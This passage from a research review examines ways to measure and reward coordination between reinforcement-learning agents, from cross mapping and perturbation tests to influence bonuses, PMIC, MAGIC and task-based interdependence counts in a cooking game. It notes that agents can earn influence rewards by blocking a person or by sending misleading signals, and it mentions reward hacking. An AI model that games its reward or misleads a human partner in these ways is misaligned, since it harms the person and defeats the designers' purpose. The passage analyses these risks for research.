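The reward scale is unclear. Barton and colleagues call the figures log-scaled, but they also describe the trained predators' reward as roughly ten times higher. If the figures were natural logarithms, the trained predators would have earned about 140,000 times as much as the Chasers. If they were ordinary averages, the ratio would be about 7, which is closer to the reported tenfold difference. The order of the three conditions is the same either way.

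The trained predators earned by far the most reward while hardly responding to the pendulum, whereas the Spring predators responded strongly and earned much less. More dependence did not go with more success, which is a problem for using dependence as a training goal.

The Chasers are a useful check on indirect influence. The prey had learned to keep away from predators, so it may have dodged the pendulum predator too, and the Chasers would then have turned with the prey. Their score was indistinguishable from zero, so the pendulum predator probably had little influence on them through the prey.

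But the pendulum test could also have missed some real teamwork. Trained predators might coordinate by covering whichever side of the prey a teammate leaves open. A teammate that swings back and forth and ignores the prey gives them no useful cue, and they had never encountered one in training. Spring predators would pass the test whether or not their partner was hunting, because the springs pull on them wherever the partner goes. The result therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the trained predators responded little to a teammate's position when that teammate wasn't hunting.

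*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026), a preprint under review, reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers trained pairs of predators to hunt on a small grid, using tables of values instead of neural networks. They combined two learning methods for each side with six settings for speed and stamina, for 24 combinations in total. On a 5 by 5 grid, the trained predators arrived together at a capture more often than random predators in 20 of the combinations. But in 21 they were on opposite sides of the prey less often, and mostly approached it from the same side.

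The researchers also compared how much each pair caught with how much its members caught when each hunted beside a random partner. The pair did better than its members' separate results would predict in only two of the 24 combinations, and both advantages disappeared when the predators stopped making occasional random moves. No pair had such an advantage on a larger grid. Two predators that each run at the nearest prey would behave in much the same way. Because one predator could catch the prey alone in this game, the result is less surprising than the one Barton and colleagues reported.

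### Problems with training on the score

The 2018 proposal would calculate the score during training rather than afterward. The most obvious obstacle is that training episodes may be too short. Barton and colleagues trained on episodes of 25 steps but needed 2,000 steps to measure influence. With E = 3 and τ = 1, a training episode yields only 23 delay vectors, and each estimate needs four close matches among them.

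The amount of data needed depends on the system. In their supplement, Sugihara and colleagues report that such methods worked for most of about 72 fish species, with noisy records of only 35 to 40 points. But the methods work best when a few variables can describe the system. If the system moves in d dimensions, a delay vector may need up to 2d + 1 entries. Four agents moving in a plane have a total of 16 position and velocity coordinates, so in the worst case each delay vector would need 33 entries, more than a 25-step episode contains. The chase probably has far fewer dimensions, because the agents' movements are not independent.

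A designer could collect delay vectors from many short episodes, as long as no vector runs across a restart. But the agents' policies change between episodes, and cross mapping assumes that the rules of the system stay the same. Cobey and Baskerville (2016) tested this assumption in *Limits to Causal Inference with State-Space Reconstruction for Infectious Disease*, using simulated epidemics in which one strain of a disease affected another. With the transmission rate fixed at 0.30, the method missed the influence in 5 of 100 simulations and never found a false influence in the opposite direction. With the rate fixed at 0.32, it missed the influence in 12 simulations and found one false influence. When the rate drifted slowly from 0.30 to 0.32, it missed the influence in 29 simulations and found 44 false ones.

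Restarts also make the method less reliable. When Cobey and Baskerville started their simulations far from the usual pattern of infection, the method detected the real influence in only 19 of 100 cases and a nonexistent reverse influence in 21. Once the simulations had settled, it detected the real influence every time. Each episode of the predator game starts from random positions and velocities and lasts only 25 steps, so the agents may spend much of it settling. Learning agents combine both conditions, since their behaviour drifts and their episodes keep restarting, but no one has measured how large the resulting errors are.

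Even a correct score would be hard to learn from, because it is a single correlation for a whole record and doesn't identify which movements raised it. The score would also arrive late, because the method uses later as well as earlier values to estimate the present one. *Causalized Convergent Cross Mapping and Its Implementation in Causality Analysis* notes this use of later values and develops a version without them, which would remove this delay but would still need a long record.

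#### Shared causes and shared rhythms

Sugihara and colleagues designed cross mapping partly to distinguish real interaction from a shared cause. In one simulation, two fish populations had no effect on each other but responded to the same random changes in temperature. The populations were correlated, yet cross mapping correctly detected no link between them. It also detected none between real sardine and anchovy catches, although sea temperature influenced both.

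Shared causes that repeat regularly are harder to rule out. Cobey and Baskerville simulated strains that had no effect on each other but shared a seasonal cycle. With the original test, which requires the score to rise with more data, they always found an influence that wasn't there. They got fewer false alarms with a stricter test, which requires the best reconstruction to be of the driver's past, because causes come before effects. However, the stricter test missed some weak influences and some in noisy systems.

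Kitchen work also has a rhythm. If two cooks each tend their own pot, the 20 steps that a soup takes to cook could give both similar cycles of fetching and serving. The original test might then find that they influence each other, even if neither has paid attention to the other.

The pendulum doesn't solve the problem during training, because a predator that moves like one can't help catch the prey, and agents rewarded for responding to it would learn to follow a useless teammate. The researchers could measure coordination in separate episodes, but the score would then describe how the agents behave with a pendulum rather than with a working partner. An experimenter also can't make a person move like a double pendulum, at least not while the person is doing a job.

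Shared habits can also look like coordination. When several actions looked equally good, some of the predators that Atif and colleagues trained chose the first one on their list, which was a move to the right. This raised the mutual information between two predators' moves, which is how much knowing one move reveals about the other, although the pair hunted no better together. Atif and colleagues had hoped to use mutual information, rather than cross mapping, to separate direct coordination from coordination through the surroundings, but it rose whenever both predators reacted to the same situation. They concluded that dependence between moves was not evidence of teamwork by itself.

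#### Strong coupling and noise

Cross mapping can fail when one series drives another so strongly that the two synchronise, because each then recovers the other equally well. Sugihara and colleagues therefore advised ruling out synchrony before concluding that influence runs both ways.

Mønster and colleagues found that weaker links could also give misleading results. In their equations y never influenced x, so the score for that influence should have stayed low. Instead, it was about 0.36 when they set the influence of x on y to 0.1, nearly 1 at 0.2, 0.43 at 0.5 and about 0.8 at 2. At 0.2, it was higher than the score for the real influence in records of up to about 100 points.

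At that setting the false score was high almost from the start and showed little sign of convergence, which would have made a careful analyst suspicious. But Barton and colleagues proposed to train on the accuracy of the reconstruction. Training on accuracy alone would reward this pair for an influence that doesn't exist.

Random variation also causes errors. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) describes cross mapping as suited to deterministic systems and worse on random ones. Learning agents take random actions to explore, especially early in training, when they could learn the most from a coordination signal. Mønster and colleagues found that noise lowered the score but had less effect on the speed of convergence, γ in their formula. They also suggested that adding noise to strongly coupled systems could make it easier to see which series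 drives the other. Exploration might therefore make it slightly easier to see which of two strongly coupled agents drives the other, even though it lowers the score for other agents.

Cross mapping can pick the wrong cause even when the data contain no noise. McCracken and Weigel (2014), in *Convergent Cross-Mapping and Pairwise Asymmetric Inference*, simulated a noiseless electrical circuit in which a varying voltage drove the current. Depending on the frequency of the voltage, the method identified either the voltage or the current as the cause. The scores for the two causal directions differed only slightly, so an analyst might have drawn no conclusion, but a training algorithm responds to small differences too.

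#### Useful and harmful dependence

A more reliable version of the score would still not distinguish help from hindrance, because the formula doesn't take the task into account. The method gave a clear result for *Didinium* and *Paramecium*, which are predator and prey. A kitchen agent that followed its human partner around empty-handed would also score high, since the human's path could be recovered almost perfectly from the agent's. Capping the score would limit how closely the agent follows but would not lead it to do anything useful.

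The effect of the reward also depends on its direction. Rewarding the agent when its own path recovers the human's encourages it to respond to the human. The reverse, rewarding it when the human's path recovers its own, encourages it to make the human respond, which it could do by standing in the way. Barton and colleagues did not specify which direction they would reward. They hoped agents would fit in with a human partner's actions, which suggests the first direction, but the agent with empty hands also meets that condition.

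### Later measures of influence between agents

In 2019 the Army researchers studied larger groups of predators. They expected the average score between pairs to fall as the number of predators grew, because each predator's coordination would be spread over more teammates. If they are right, a designer could not use the same target score for teams of different sizes.

Wu, Ghadami and colleagues (2023) analysed decisions instead of movements. *Evaluating Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Task Allocation* stud​ies teams of identical agents that divide up identical tasks without a central controller. They recorded each agent's choices over time, tested for causal influence between agents, and used the results to identify smaller groups that coordinated closely. They did this for agents following fixed rules and for agents trained by reinforcement learning, at several levels of demand. Their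 method analyses strategies that a team has already developed, so it avoids the problem of measuring agents that are still changing.

From 2019 to 2021, the Army laboratory also developed a different method, state-space perturbation, which alters what an agent perceives (Zaroukian, Fernandez and Asher, 2024, *State-Space Perturbation to Assess Multi-Agent Coordination*). The researchers record what a trained agent does in a situation. They then change one teammate's position in the agent's input, leave everything else the same, and run the agent's network again. If the agent now acts differently, its action depended on where it perceived its teammate to be.

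In the predator game, the network outputs an acceleration, which the researchers convert to a velocity. If v is the agent's original velocity along one axis and v′ is its velocity after the change, the effect is

100 × (v − v′) / v

percent. They average this over the horizontal and vertical axes. At every step they test each predator 30 times, moving each of its two teammates by five different amounts in three ways: horizontally, vertically and both at once. They discard any test that would place a teammate outside the arena. They then plot the typical change for each pair, and can also divide one agent's total by the other's to show which of them affects the other more.

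The formula divides the change in a predator's velocity by its original velocity, so the same change produces a larger effect when the predator is moving slowly. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 is an effect of 20 percent, while a fall from 0.01 to −0.09 is an effect of 1,000 percent. Zaroukian and colleagues therefore remove extreme values before summarising the results. A training signal would need a better solution, since an agent could otherwise increase its score just by moving slowly.

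The researchers have also used the method on a task in which two scouts try to reach an area guarded by a gun turret before the turret hits them. The same procedure works there because the scouts, like the predators, receive each other's relative position as part of their input.

Perturbation avoids several of the problems with cross mapping. It compares two versions of the same moment, so it doesn't need a long unbroken record. The prey stays in the same place in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The partner can hunt normally, with no need for a pendulum. But the method needs access to the agent's network, and it can't work the same way on a person, who can't go through the same moment twice. With a human partner, it would measure only the agent's dependence on the human, which is the direction that matters most for detecting self-sufficient play.

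This measure captures only the agent's immediate response, so it would miss an agent that first reacts to its partner several steps later. Some of the altered positions may also create situations that the agent never met in training. And a large change in velocity doesn't show whether the response was useful. The measure would count a predator as coordinating even if it swerved to avoid hitting a teammate and let the prey escape.

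No published study appears to have trained agents on a cross-mapping score, and Barton and colleagues knew of none when they proposed the idea. Researchers who have since added influence to the reward have calculated it in other ways. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, estimates how much an agent's action affects the next state of each teammate. The agent therefore receives a value at every step and doesn't have to wait for a record of its movements.

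## Rewarding an agent for influencing its partner

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) proposed a coordination drive that rewards an agent for changing what its partner does. They noted that cross mapping, which Barton and colleagues had used, handles random effects poorly, and they compared probabilities of single actions instead. They revised the paper in 2019, and much of the later work on rewarding influence builds on it or competes with it.

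### Calculating the reward

After each action, the agent's reward for influence takes four steps to compute:

1. Take the other actions that the agent could have chosen in the same situation.
2. For each of them, work out how likely the partner would have been to respond in each possible way.
3. Average these predictions, giving more weight to actions the agent was more likely to choose. The average describes how the partner would behave if it took no account of the agent.
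4. Compare the average with the partner's probabilities given what the agent actually did. The further apart they are, the larger the reward.

Write a for the agent's action, h for the human's, s for the situation and ã for an action the agent might have taken. The reward for influence is

c = D[ p(h | a, s) ‖ Σ p(h | ã, s) p(ã | s) ]

where the sum runs over all the actions ã. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q:

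D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(h) log₂ [ P(h) / Q(h) ]

It is zero if the two sets are the same and positive otherwise, and with this logarithm its unit is the bit. If the agent has several partners, it receives the sum of its influence on each. Its total reward is αe + βc, where e is the reward from the environment and α and β are weights.

Suppose a human passes an onion with probability 0.9 if the agent waits at the counter and 0.3 if it leaves, and the agent does each half the time. On average, the human passes with probability 0.6. The rewards for the agent's two actions are

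waiting: 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.33 bits

leaving: 0.3 log₂(0.3/0.6) + 0.7 log₂(0.7/0.4) ≈ 0.27 bits

Their average, about 0.30 bits, is the mutual information between the agent's action and the human's. This is true in general, because mutual information is the average of these divergences over the agent's own choices:

I(A; H | s) = Σ p(a | s) D[ p(h | a, s) ‖ p(h | s) ]

Jaques and colleagues reward each action according to its own divergence instead of giving every action the average divergence. They expected this to help the agent learn which of its actions affected its partner.

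### The same score for waiting and for blocking

In the example, the agent earns a reward for leaving the counter, even though leaving makes the human less likely to pass, because any change in the human's behaviour earns a reward.

Now suppose the agent never waits for onions. It stands in the human's way half the time and stands aside the other half. The human passes with probability 0.9 if the way is clear and 0.3 if it is blocked. These are the same probabilities as before, so the agent earns 0.33 bits for standing aside, 0.27 for blocking and 0.30 on average. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the agent earns this reward whether or not its influence benefits the agent or its target.

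The bonus also depends on the agent's habits, because they affect the average in step 3. If the agent waits at the counter nine times in ten, the human's average probability of passing rises to 0.84. The agent then receives only 0.02 bits for waiting but 1.04 for leaving. If it always waits, it receives nothing, even though the human passes as often as possible. An agent rewarded only for influence would do best by waiting about 53 percent of the time. A strong enough task reward can outweigh this, but the bonus still discourages a steady habit that the human could rely on.

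The influence reward also works in the opposite direction from the one Barton and colleagues seemed to want, since it measures how much the human responds to the agent. It doesn't rule out self-sufficient play, because an agent could cook every soup alone, ignore every onion on the counter and still earn a bonus whenever the human had to step around it.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where five artificial agents collect apples worth one point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more remain, so a group that picks too quickly ruins its own supply. In both games, an agent can also give up one point to deduct 50 from another agent's score.

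Each agent had its own reward, so it could gain by leaving the cleaning to others or by picking too much. Part of the difficulty in such mixed-motive games is getting self-interested agents to cooperate at all. Two cooks who share a reward don't have that problem, and no people took part in the games, so good results are weak evidence of how rewarding influence would affect an agent that shares its reward with a person.

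The first experiment used the basic version of the reward, which has two strict requirements. The partner must see the agent's action before choosing its own, and the calculation needs the partner's exact action probabilities. Jaques and colleagues met the first requirement by having some agents, the influencers, act before the others, and the second by reading the probabilities directly from the other agents' networks.

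The researchers compared agents rewarded for influence with ordinary agents and with a "visible actions" baseline, whose agents could see what others did but received no reward for influence. This baseline separates the effect of the reward from that of the extra information. Seeing the actions helped somewhat, and the influence reward eventually led to significantly higher group totals in both games. For each method, they searched for the best settings, then trained agents five times with those settings, using a different random seed each time.

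Later experiments rewarded influence through messages and influence estimated with a learned model of the other agents. The table gives the final group totals, along with those for inequity aversion, an earlier method that penalises an agent when its reward differs too much from the group's.

| Method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
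| Influence, basic version | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with a learned model | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the ordinary agents in both games, but none beat inequity aversion in both. Agents trained with inequity aversion have the advantage of seeing each other's rewards, which the influence reward doesn't require.

A group's total reward can also be misleading. In Harvest, the total can rise if one agent never learns to pick apples, because the apples then last longer for the others. Jaques and colleagues discarded the training runs in which this happened, as earlier researchers had done. They also multiplied the totals by a measure of equality, and the influence agents still had the highest final scores.

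#### An agent whose movements signalled apples

To find out how influence had helped, the researchers watched recordings of high-scoring groups. In one Cleanup group, only one agent had trained with the influence reward. The others wandered while they waited for apples to grow, but this agent moved only to fetch an apple. When it set off, a nearby agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own field of view, and changed course. When it stayed still, an agent that had been cleaning the river could infer that no apples had grown yet.

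Here the influence helped the agents that responded, because they learned about apples they couldn't see. The signal worked only because the influencer mostly kept still, so other agents could tell what its movements meant. This is one case from a group chosen for its high score, so it doesn't show how often such signals develop.

In a smaller test, an agent could eat apples straight away or first open a box in which another agent was trapped. Ordinary agents never opened the box once their behaviour had settled, while agents with the influence reward opened it in 88 percent of games. Freeing a trapped partner greatly changes what the partner can do, but so would locking up a free one, which the game did not allow.

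In the best Cleanup setting, the agents that responded to the influencer also received the influence reward. This is closer to what Barton and colleagues intended, because it rewards an agent for letting a partner's action change its own. Jaques and colleagues found that sharing the reward in this way helped only sometimes, and the best Harvest setting did not use it.

With a human partner, this reversed reward would be easier to compute than the original. The designer can run the agent's own network with a different human action as input, and only has to estimate how often the human takes each action. But the agent could still earn the reward by responding in useless ways, such as following the human around.

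### Influence through messages

Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that an agent may be able to influence another "in a non-cooperative way". They thought that whether the reward led to cooperation might depend on the task and on the balance between the reward's two parts. They also argued that agents could avoid the problem by influencing each other only through messages.

In their second experiment, each agent chose a symbol at every step, and the others received it at the next step. An agent's choice of symbol earned the influence reward, but its movements earned only the reward from the game. The researchers concluded that influential messages must contain useful information, because a listener can ignore a message, whereas a partner can't ignore having its way blocked. Listeners learn only from the game's reward, so they will come to respond to a message only if doing so helps them collect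 apples.

The results fit this argument. In Cleanup, the best setting gave agents no game reward for their choice of symbols, so rewarding influence alone was enough to train useful messages. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 percent of steps, which suggests that listeners were selective. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Part of this correlation could arise because agents that learn well for other reasons both use messages better and collect more apples.

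#### Would the argument hold for people?

The argument depends on how listeners learn. The artificial listeners didn't know what the symbols meant at first, and learned to respond to them only when doing so increased their reward. A person would start with expectations about what a signal means and may follow it before finding out whether it is reliable.

Suppose the agent controls a light on the counter, and the person passes with probability 0.9 when the light is green and 0.3 when it is red. If the agent sets the light by tossing a coin, its average reward is 0.30 bits, the same as before, even though the light carries no information about the kitchen. An artificial listener would eventually learn to ignore the light, and the agent's reward would drop to zero, but a person who works with the agent for ten minutes might trust the light throughout.

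Jaques and colleagues recognised part of this problem. Their agents met repeatedly, so an agent that sent unreliable messages would lose its influence, but the researchers noted that this safeguard might not exist in a single encounter. Repetition doesn't remove the problem completely, because a listener who gains on balance from following a light that is usually right will keep following it, and the agent can then also earn influence from an occasional false signal. No published study appears to have tested whether messages trained in this way mislead people.

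Sharing the task reward with the person would give the agent a reason to be truthful, because a misleading light would mean fewer soups for both of them. An agent whose messages earned only the influence reward, as in the best Cleanup setting, would not have that reason, and only the listener's caution would keep it honest.

### Predicting how a person would have responded

The third experiment removed the need to read the other agents' action probabilities from their networks, which a designer couldn't do with a person. Each agent instead had a model of the others, a part of its own network that learned to predict their next actions from what the agent had seen. The agent could give this model an action it hadn't taken and estimate how the others would have responded. It also no longer had to act first, because it was now influencing their next action instead of their current one.

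For comparison, Jaques and colleagues trained agents that learned the same kind of model but received no reward for influence. Learning to predict the others helped, but the agents that also earned the influence reward did consistently better.

Using the learned model with a human partner brings back the original difficulty that people are hard to predict. The influence reward makes this difficulty worse because the agent has to predict how the person would have responded to something the agent didn't do. If the agent nearly always leaves the counter, it has few records of what the person does when the agent waits, and those are the records it needs most.

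Errors in the model's predictions don't cancel out in the reward. Suppose a person passes with probability 0.6 whatever the agent does, but the model predicts 0.7 if the agent waits and 0.5 if it leaves. The errors are equal and opposite, yet the agent earns about 0.03 bits on average because the divergence is never negative. If the model predicts 0.9 and 0.3, the agent earns the full 0.30 bits for influence it doesn't have. Conversely, if a person responds strongly to the agent but the model predicts the same behavior whatever the agent does, the agent earns nothing.

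Jaques and colleagues expected the estimates to be noisy, so they gave the reward only when the other agent was in view, where predictions are more accurate. They noted that this could encourage agents to stay close to each other and considered that reasonable, since people also like company. They also mentioned that other researchers had earlier designed game characters to maximise their control over a player's next state, and that these characters mostly stayed near the player. In a narrow kitchen, an agent that behaves this way could constantly get in a person's way.

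### Rewarding simultaneous actions

The basic reward works only if one player responds to the other, but cooks often act at the same moment. If two players choose independently once they have seen the situation, the mutual information between their simultaneous actions is always zero. Kim, Jung and colleagues pointed out in *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that a reward based on this mutual information would then have no effect. Their solution, first published in 2020 in *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives all agents a shared random signal.

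Suppose two cooks must each choose the left or the right pot, and they collide if they choose the same one. If each tosses a separate coin to decide, their choices have zero mutual information and they collide half the time. If both see the same coin, and the first has learned to go left on heads and right on tails while the second has learned the opposite, they never collide. Each cook's choice is still random, but it can now be predicted exactly from the other's, so the mutual information is one bit.

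Mutual information is hard to calculate exactly for complex agents, so the method, called VM3-AC, maximises a quantity that can't exceed it:

I(a₁; a₂ | s) ≥ H(a₂ | s) + E[ log q(a₂ | a₁, s) ]

Here H is the entropy of the second agent's action, which is higher when the action is more varied, and q is a learned prediction of that action from the first agent's action. The agents are therefore rewarded for behaviour that is varied but still predictable from their partners' behaviour. In one game, four predators start together in the middle of the map, and it takes two of them to catch a prey. Early in training, the VM3-AC predators explored in pairs, while predators rewarded only for varied behaviour tended to explore separately.

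Kim and colleagues tested VM3-AC on several simulated movement tasks, with seven random seeds each. Agents trained with VM3-AC did better than those trained with a version of the social influence reward, which did better than those trained with the basic algorithm.

After training, the researchers fixed the shared signal at its average value, so the agents no longer needed to share anything. Teams of two, three and four predators then scored 409, 743 and 1,147, compared with 413, 734 and 1,123 with the random signal. With the signal fixed, the agents choose independently in any given situation, so the mutual information that training had rewarded is zero. The teams still performed about as well, which suggests that the reward helped them find good joint behaviour during training and that their choices no longer had to depend on each other afterwards.

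This is convenient for an agent that will work with a person, who can't receive the shared signal. But the agents learned their behaviour with partners that did receive it, and a person may not do the partner's part of that behaviour.

### Rewarding useful influence

Two partners can depend on each other closely and still do badly. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a game in which two agents rescue animals. Its payoffs are close to those of the climbing game, with animals A, B and C in place of the three actions, so the agents do best when both rescue A.

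Agents trained with two methods that only maximised mutual information, one of them VM3-AC, were more likely to end up rescuing B or C than agents trained with the researchers' own method. Both methods' measures of dependence could also be higher for these worse choices than for A. A pair that has settled on C would have to stop choosing it to discover A, and would risk losing some of the bonus as well as the task reward. The bonus can therefore make a shadowed equilibrium even harder to find.

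PMIC, short for progressive mutual information collaboration, sorts the team's games into two collections. A game goes into the good collection if its total reward beats both the recent average and the worst game already there, and otherwise into the bad one. The bonus is

α I₊(s; u) − β I₋(s; u)

where s is the full situation and u is the joint action. I₊ estimates the mutual information between s and u from the good games, and I₋ estimates it from the bad ones. The agents earn more when they act as they did in good games and less when they act as they did in bad ones.

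Li and colleagues tested both halves of the bonus in the rescue game. When they computed the positive half only from games in which both agents rescued C, new agents learned to rescue C. When they added the negative half to agents that had already settled on a worse animal, those agents gradually came to earn more reward than agents without it. The full method outscored competing methods in tasks with up to 24 predators and improved on a leading algorithm in combat scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*. The researchers listed several limits, including the lack of a theoretical guarantee and the large effect of the two weights on the results.

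In PMIC, I(s; u) measures how closely the team's joint action follows the situation, so it doesn't measure coordination in the sense of dependence between partners. Two cooks who each run their own pot by fixed rules would score as high as two who cook together, if their joint actions were equally varied. The sorting might not correct this. In Counter Circuit, one cook can earn a good score alone, so the best early games might all be solo performances, and PMIC would reinforce them.

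*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* instead measures whether the agent could affect its partner from its current situation, whatever action it actually takes. It estimates the mutual information between the agent's action and the partner's next state, assuming the agent chooses among all its actions with equal probability. Its example is a robot standing close to another robot and in its path.

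In simulated tasks, this method mostly scored higher than PMIC and the social influence reward, although its lead was small with four predators and it tied with PMIC in one task with three agents. But an agent can also influence its partner by getting in the way. In the corridor of Counter Circuit, it could earn this bonus by standing in front of the human.

#### Recent successors

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, addressed this weakness directly. They wanted to reward delayed help, such as giving way to a teammate who then reaches the prey several steps later, without rewarding an agent that sends its teammate the wrong way. Their method uses a learned model of the game to simulate several steps ahead, once with the action the agent took and again with alternatives, and measures how much the teammates' futures differ. It then multiplies this effect by a gate between 0 and 1, which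 depends on whether the team's prospects improved:

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the task reward, and V estimates the future task reward from a given situation. The gate is close to 1 if A is high and close to 0 if A is low.

The gate can distinguish the two versions of the kitchen example. If the agent waits at the counter and the human brings an onion, the team's prospects improve and the agent keeps most of its bonus. If the agent blocks the human's way to the pot, the team's prospects worsen and the agent loses most of its bonus. However, the gate is the same for the whole team, so if the agent gets in the human's way just as another soup is served, the team's prospects may improve overall and the agent would earn a bonus for blocking the human. Simulating several steps of a person's behaviour is also harder than predicting the next action.

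On average, the method's final results were 26.9 percent better than those of earlier leading methods in simple movement games and 10.1 percent better in *StarCraft II*. Yu and colleagues also tested PMIC. In one *StarCraft II* scenario, it won 61.2 percent of games, compared with 54.8 percent for a standard algorithm without such a bonus. In another, it won 89.3 percent and the standard algorithm won 94.1 percent. Researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its competitors, but the comparison suggests that a mutual information bonus can make a team perform worse than it would with no bonus.

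*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) applies almost the same score as Jaques and colleagues to automated cars merging onto a motorway, but combines it with each car's contribution to the team's results. It also gives a car's possible actions equal weight in the average, instead of weighting them by how likely the car is to take them. With this change, the agent in the kitchen example would still earn 0.33 bits for waiting even if it always waited.

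The simulated motorway included human-driven cars, but Teng and colleagues treated them as part of the environment and measured influence only between the automated ones. In dense traffic, their system's success rate was 66 percent higher than the highest among competing methods, and its crash rate was 56 percent lower than the lowest. These figures are for the complete system, which includes separate safety checks, so they don't measure how much the influence reward contributed.

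Other recent methods reward influence on the task more than influence on the partner. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) focuses the agents' influence on key parts of the situation, and *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards an agent for changing the situation more than its average action would. In a kitchen, such a method could reward an agent for filling a pot rather than for making the human change course, though an agent can fill a pot without help.

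Bonuses of this kind are also difficult to balance against the task reward, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) calls them "brittle to tune". *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) keeps mutual information out of the agents' reward. A language model writes candidate reward functions, and before it writes the next ones, the researchers tell it how much the resulting agents' actions depend on each other. They choose the final reward function only by how well its agents do the task, to prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The language model could still learn to write candidates that raise the dependence score, but a candidate that does so at the expense of the task won't be chosen.

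## Counting the actions by which partners enable each other

A bonus for influence can reward an agent as much for blocking a person's way as for waiting at the counter, because its calculation ignores the task. Biswas and colleagues compared the COLE and HSP agents using a measure that does depend on the task, because it singles out the cases in which one cook enables the other to help make a soup.

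### Preconditions and effects

The measure uses terms from automated planning to describe the game. Every action has preconditions, facts that must be true before a cook can take it, and effects, facts that it makes true or false. A cook can pick up an onion from the counter only if one is there, and putting an onion on the counter makes that precondition true.

Write add(a) for the facts that an action a makes true, and pre(a) for the facts it requires. Suppose player j takes action aⱼ, and some steps later player i takes action aᵢ. The two actions are interdependent if

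add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ)

which means that everything the earlier action makes true is something the later action requires. Player j is called the giver and player i the receiver, and each pair of actions concerns a particular object, such as the onion.

This condition alone would give a high score to two cooks who pass one onion back and forth for the whole game. Biswas and colleagues therefore follow the object to the end of the game and check two more things:

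- The pair must be goal-reaching, meaning that the object's final state is part of the goal. An onion has to end up in a soup.
- The pair must be non-looping. The giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have had it in that state before.

A pair that meets both conditions is a constructive interdependence. This is close to cooperation as defined earlier. All other interdependent pairs are non-constructive.

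Suppose a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter at step 40. The table shows how the measure applies to four ways the game could continue.

| What happens to the onion | Interdependent? | Constructive? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks it up at step 46 and puts it in a pot, and it becomes part of a soup | Yes | Yes |
| The agent picks it up and puts it back, and the person takes it again | Yes | No, because it returned to the giver |
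| The agent picks it up and is still holding it when the game ends | Yes | No, because it never reached a soup |
| The agent never touches it | No | No |

In the last case there is no pair to count, but the researchers still record the person's action as a trigger, an action that could have enabled one by the partner. They compare triggers with the pairs that followed to calculate how many of a partner's triggers an agent leaves unused.

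The designer has to write the preconditions and effects by hand, and small choices can change the count. For example, putting an onion down also frees the cook's hands. If the designer listed that as an effect, the onion pass would no longer count, because the receiver doesn't need the giver's hands to be free. Biswas and colleagues avoid this by listing only one effect, that the onion is on the counter.

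The measure also does not account for efficiency. If a cook standing next to the pot with an onion puts it on the counter for the partner to add, this counts as a constructive interdependence even though it wastes time. Two cooks who each tend their own pot have no constructive interdependencies, however well they divide the work.

### Four agents and a partner who only passes onions

The researchers applied the measure to agents from four published methods (FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE). Each method trains an agent for task reward with a varied population of simulated partners. The researchers tested the agents in Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, and Forced Coordination, where it is required.

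The simplest test, in Counter Circuit, used a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter. The agent only had to pick them up, cook them and serve the soup. Over 50 runs, MEP averaged 43 points and left 76 percent of the offered onions unused, while COLE averaged 36 points and left 89 percent unused. HSP and FCP used none of the onions and served no soup.

The researchers also calculated how many constructive interdependencies would have occurred if both cooks had followed the passing strategy. The result was 6.59 for MEP and 4.43 for COLE, compared with actual counts of 0.83 and 0.60. This maximum seems to depend on how many soups each team served, because it is zero for HSP and FCP. MEP's 43 points correspond to about 2.2 soups, which would contain 6.5 onions, close to the calculated 6.59.

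The paper's table gives 0.83 constructive interdependencies for MEP, but its text gives 1.83. Both numbers are far below 6.59, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is right.

The HSP and FCP agents apparently failed because they couldn't cope with a partner that behaved so differently from their training partners. Self-sufficient play doesn't explain the failure, since an agent that ignored its partner and cooked alone should have served something.

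### Copies and human proxies

When the researchers paired each agent with a copy of itself in Counter Circuit, the FCP pair scored 60 points with no interdependent actions, so the two cooks must have worked separately. The MEP pair scored 100 with about one constructive interdependence and ten non-constructive ones, so these cooks handled each other's objects, but rarely in a way the measure counts as useful.

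With a human proxy as the partner, more cooperation did not mean more soup.

| Agent with a human proxy in Counter Circuit | Task reward | Constructive interdependencies |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 4.50 |
| MEP | 140 | 1.05 |
| COLE | 100 | 7.52 |
| FCP | 100 | 6.02 |

The two agents with the most constructive interdependencies earned the least. Four agents are too few to establish a trend, and they may also differ in how well they cook. But the result is a reason not to assume that more interdependence is always better.

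MEP's constructive counts with the proxy, 1.05 in Counter Circuit and 29.5 in Forced Coordination, are identical to its counts with a copy of itself, although its rewards and non-constructive counts differ. This could be a coincidence or a transcription error, so the figures need checking.

### The same agents with people

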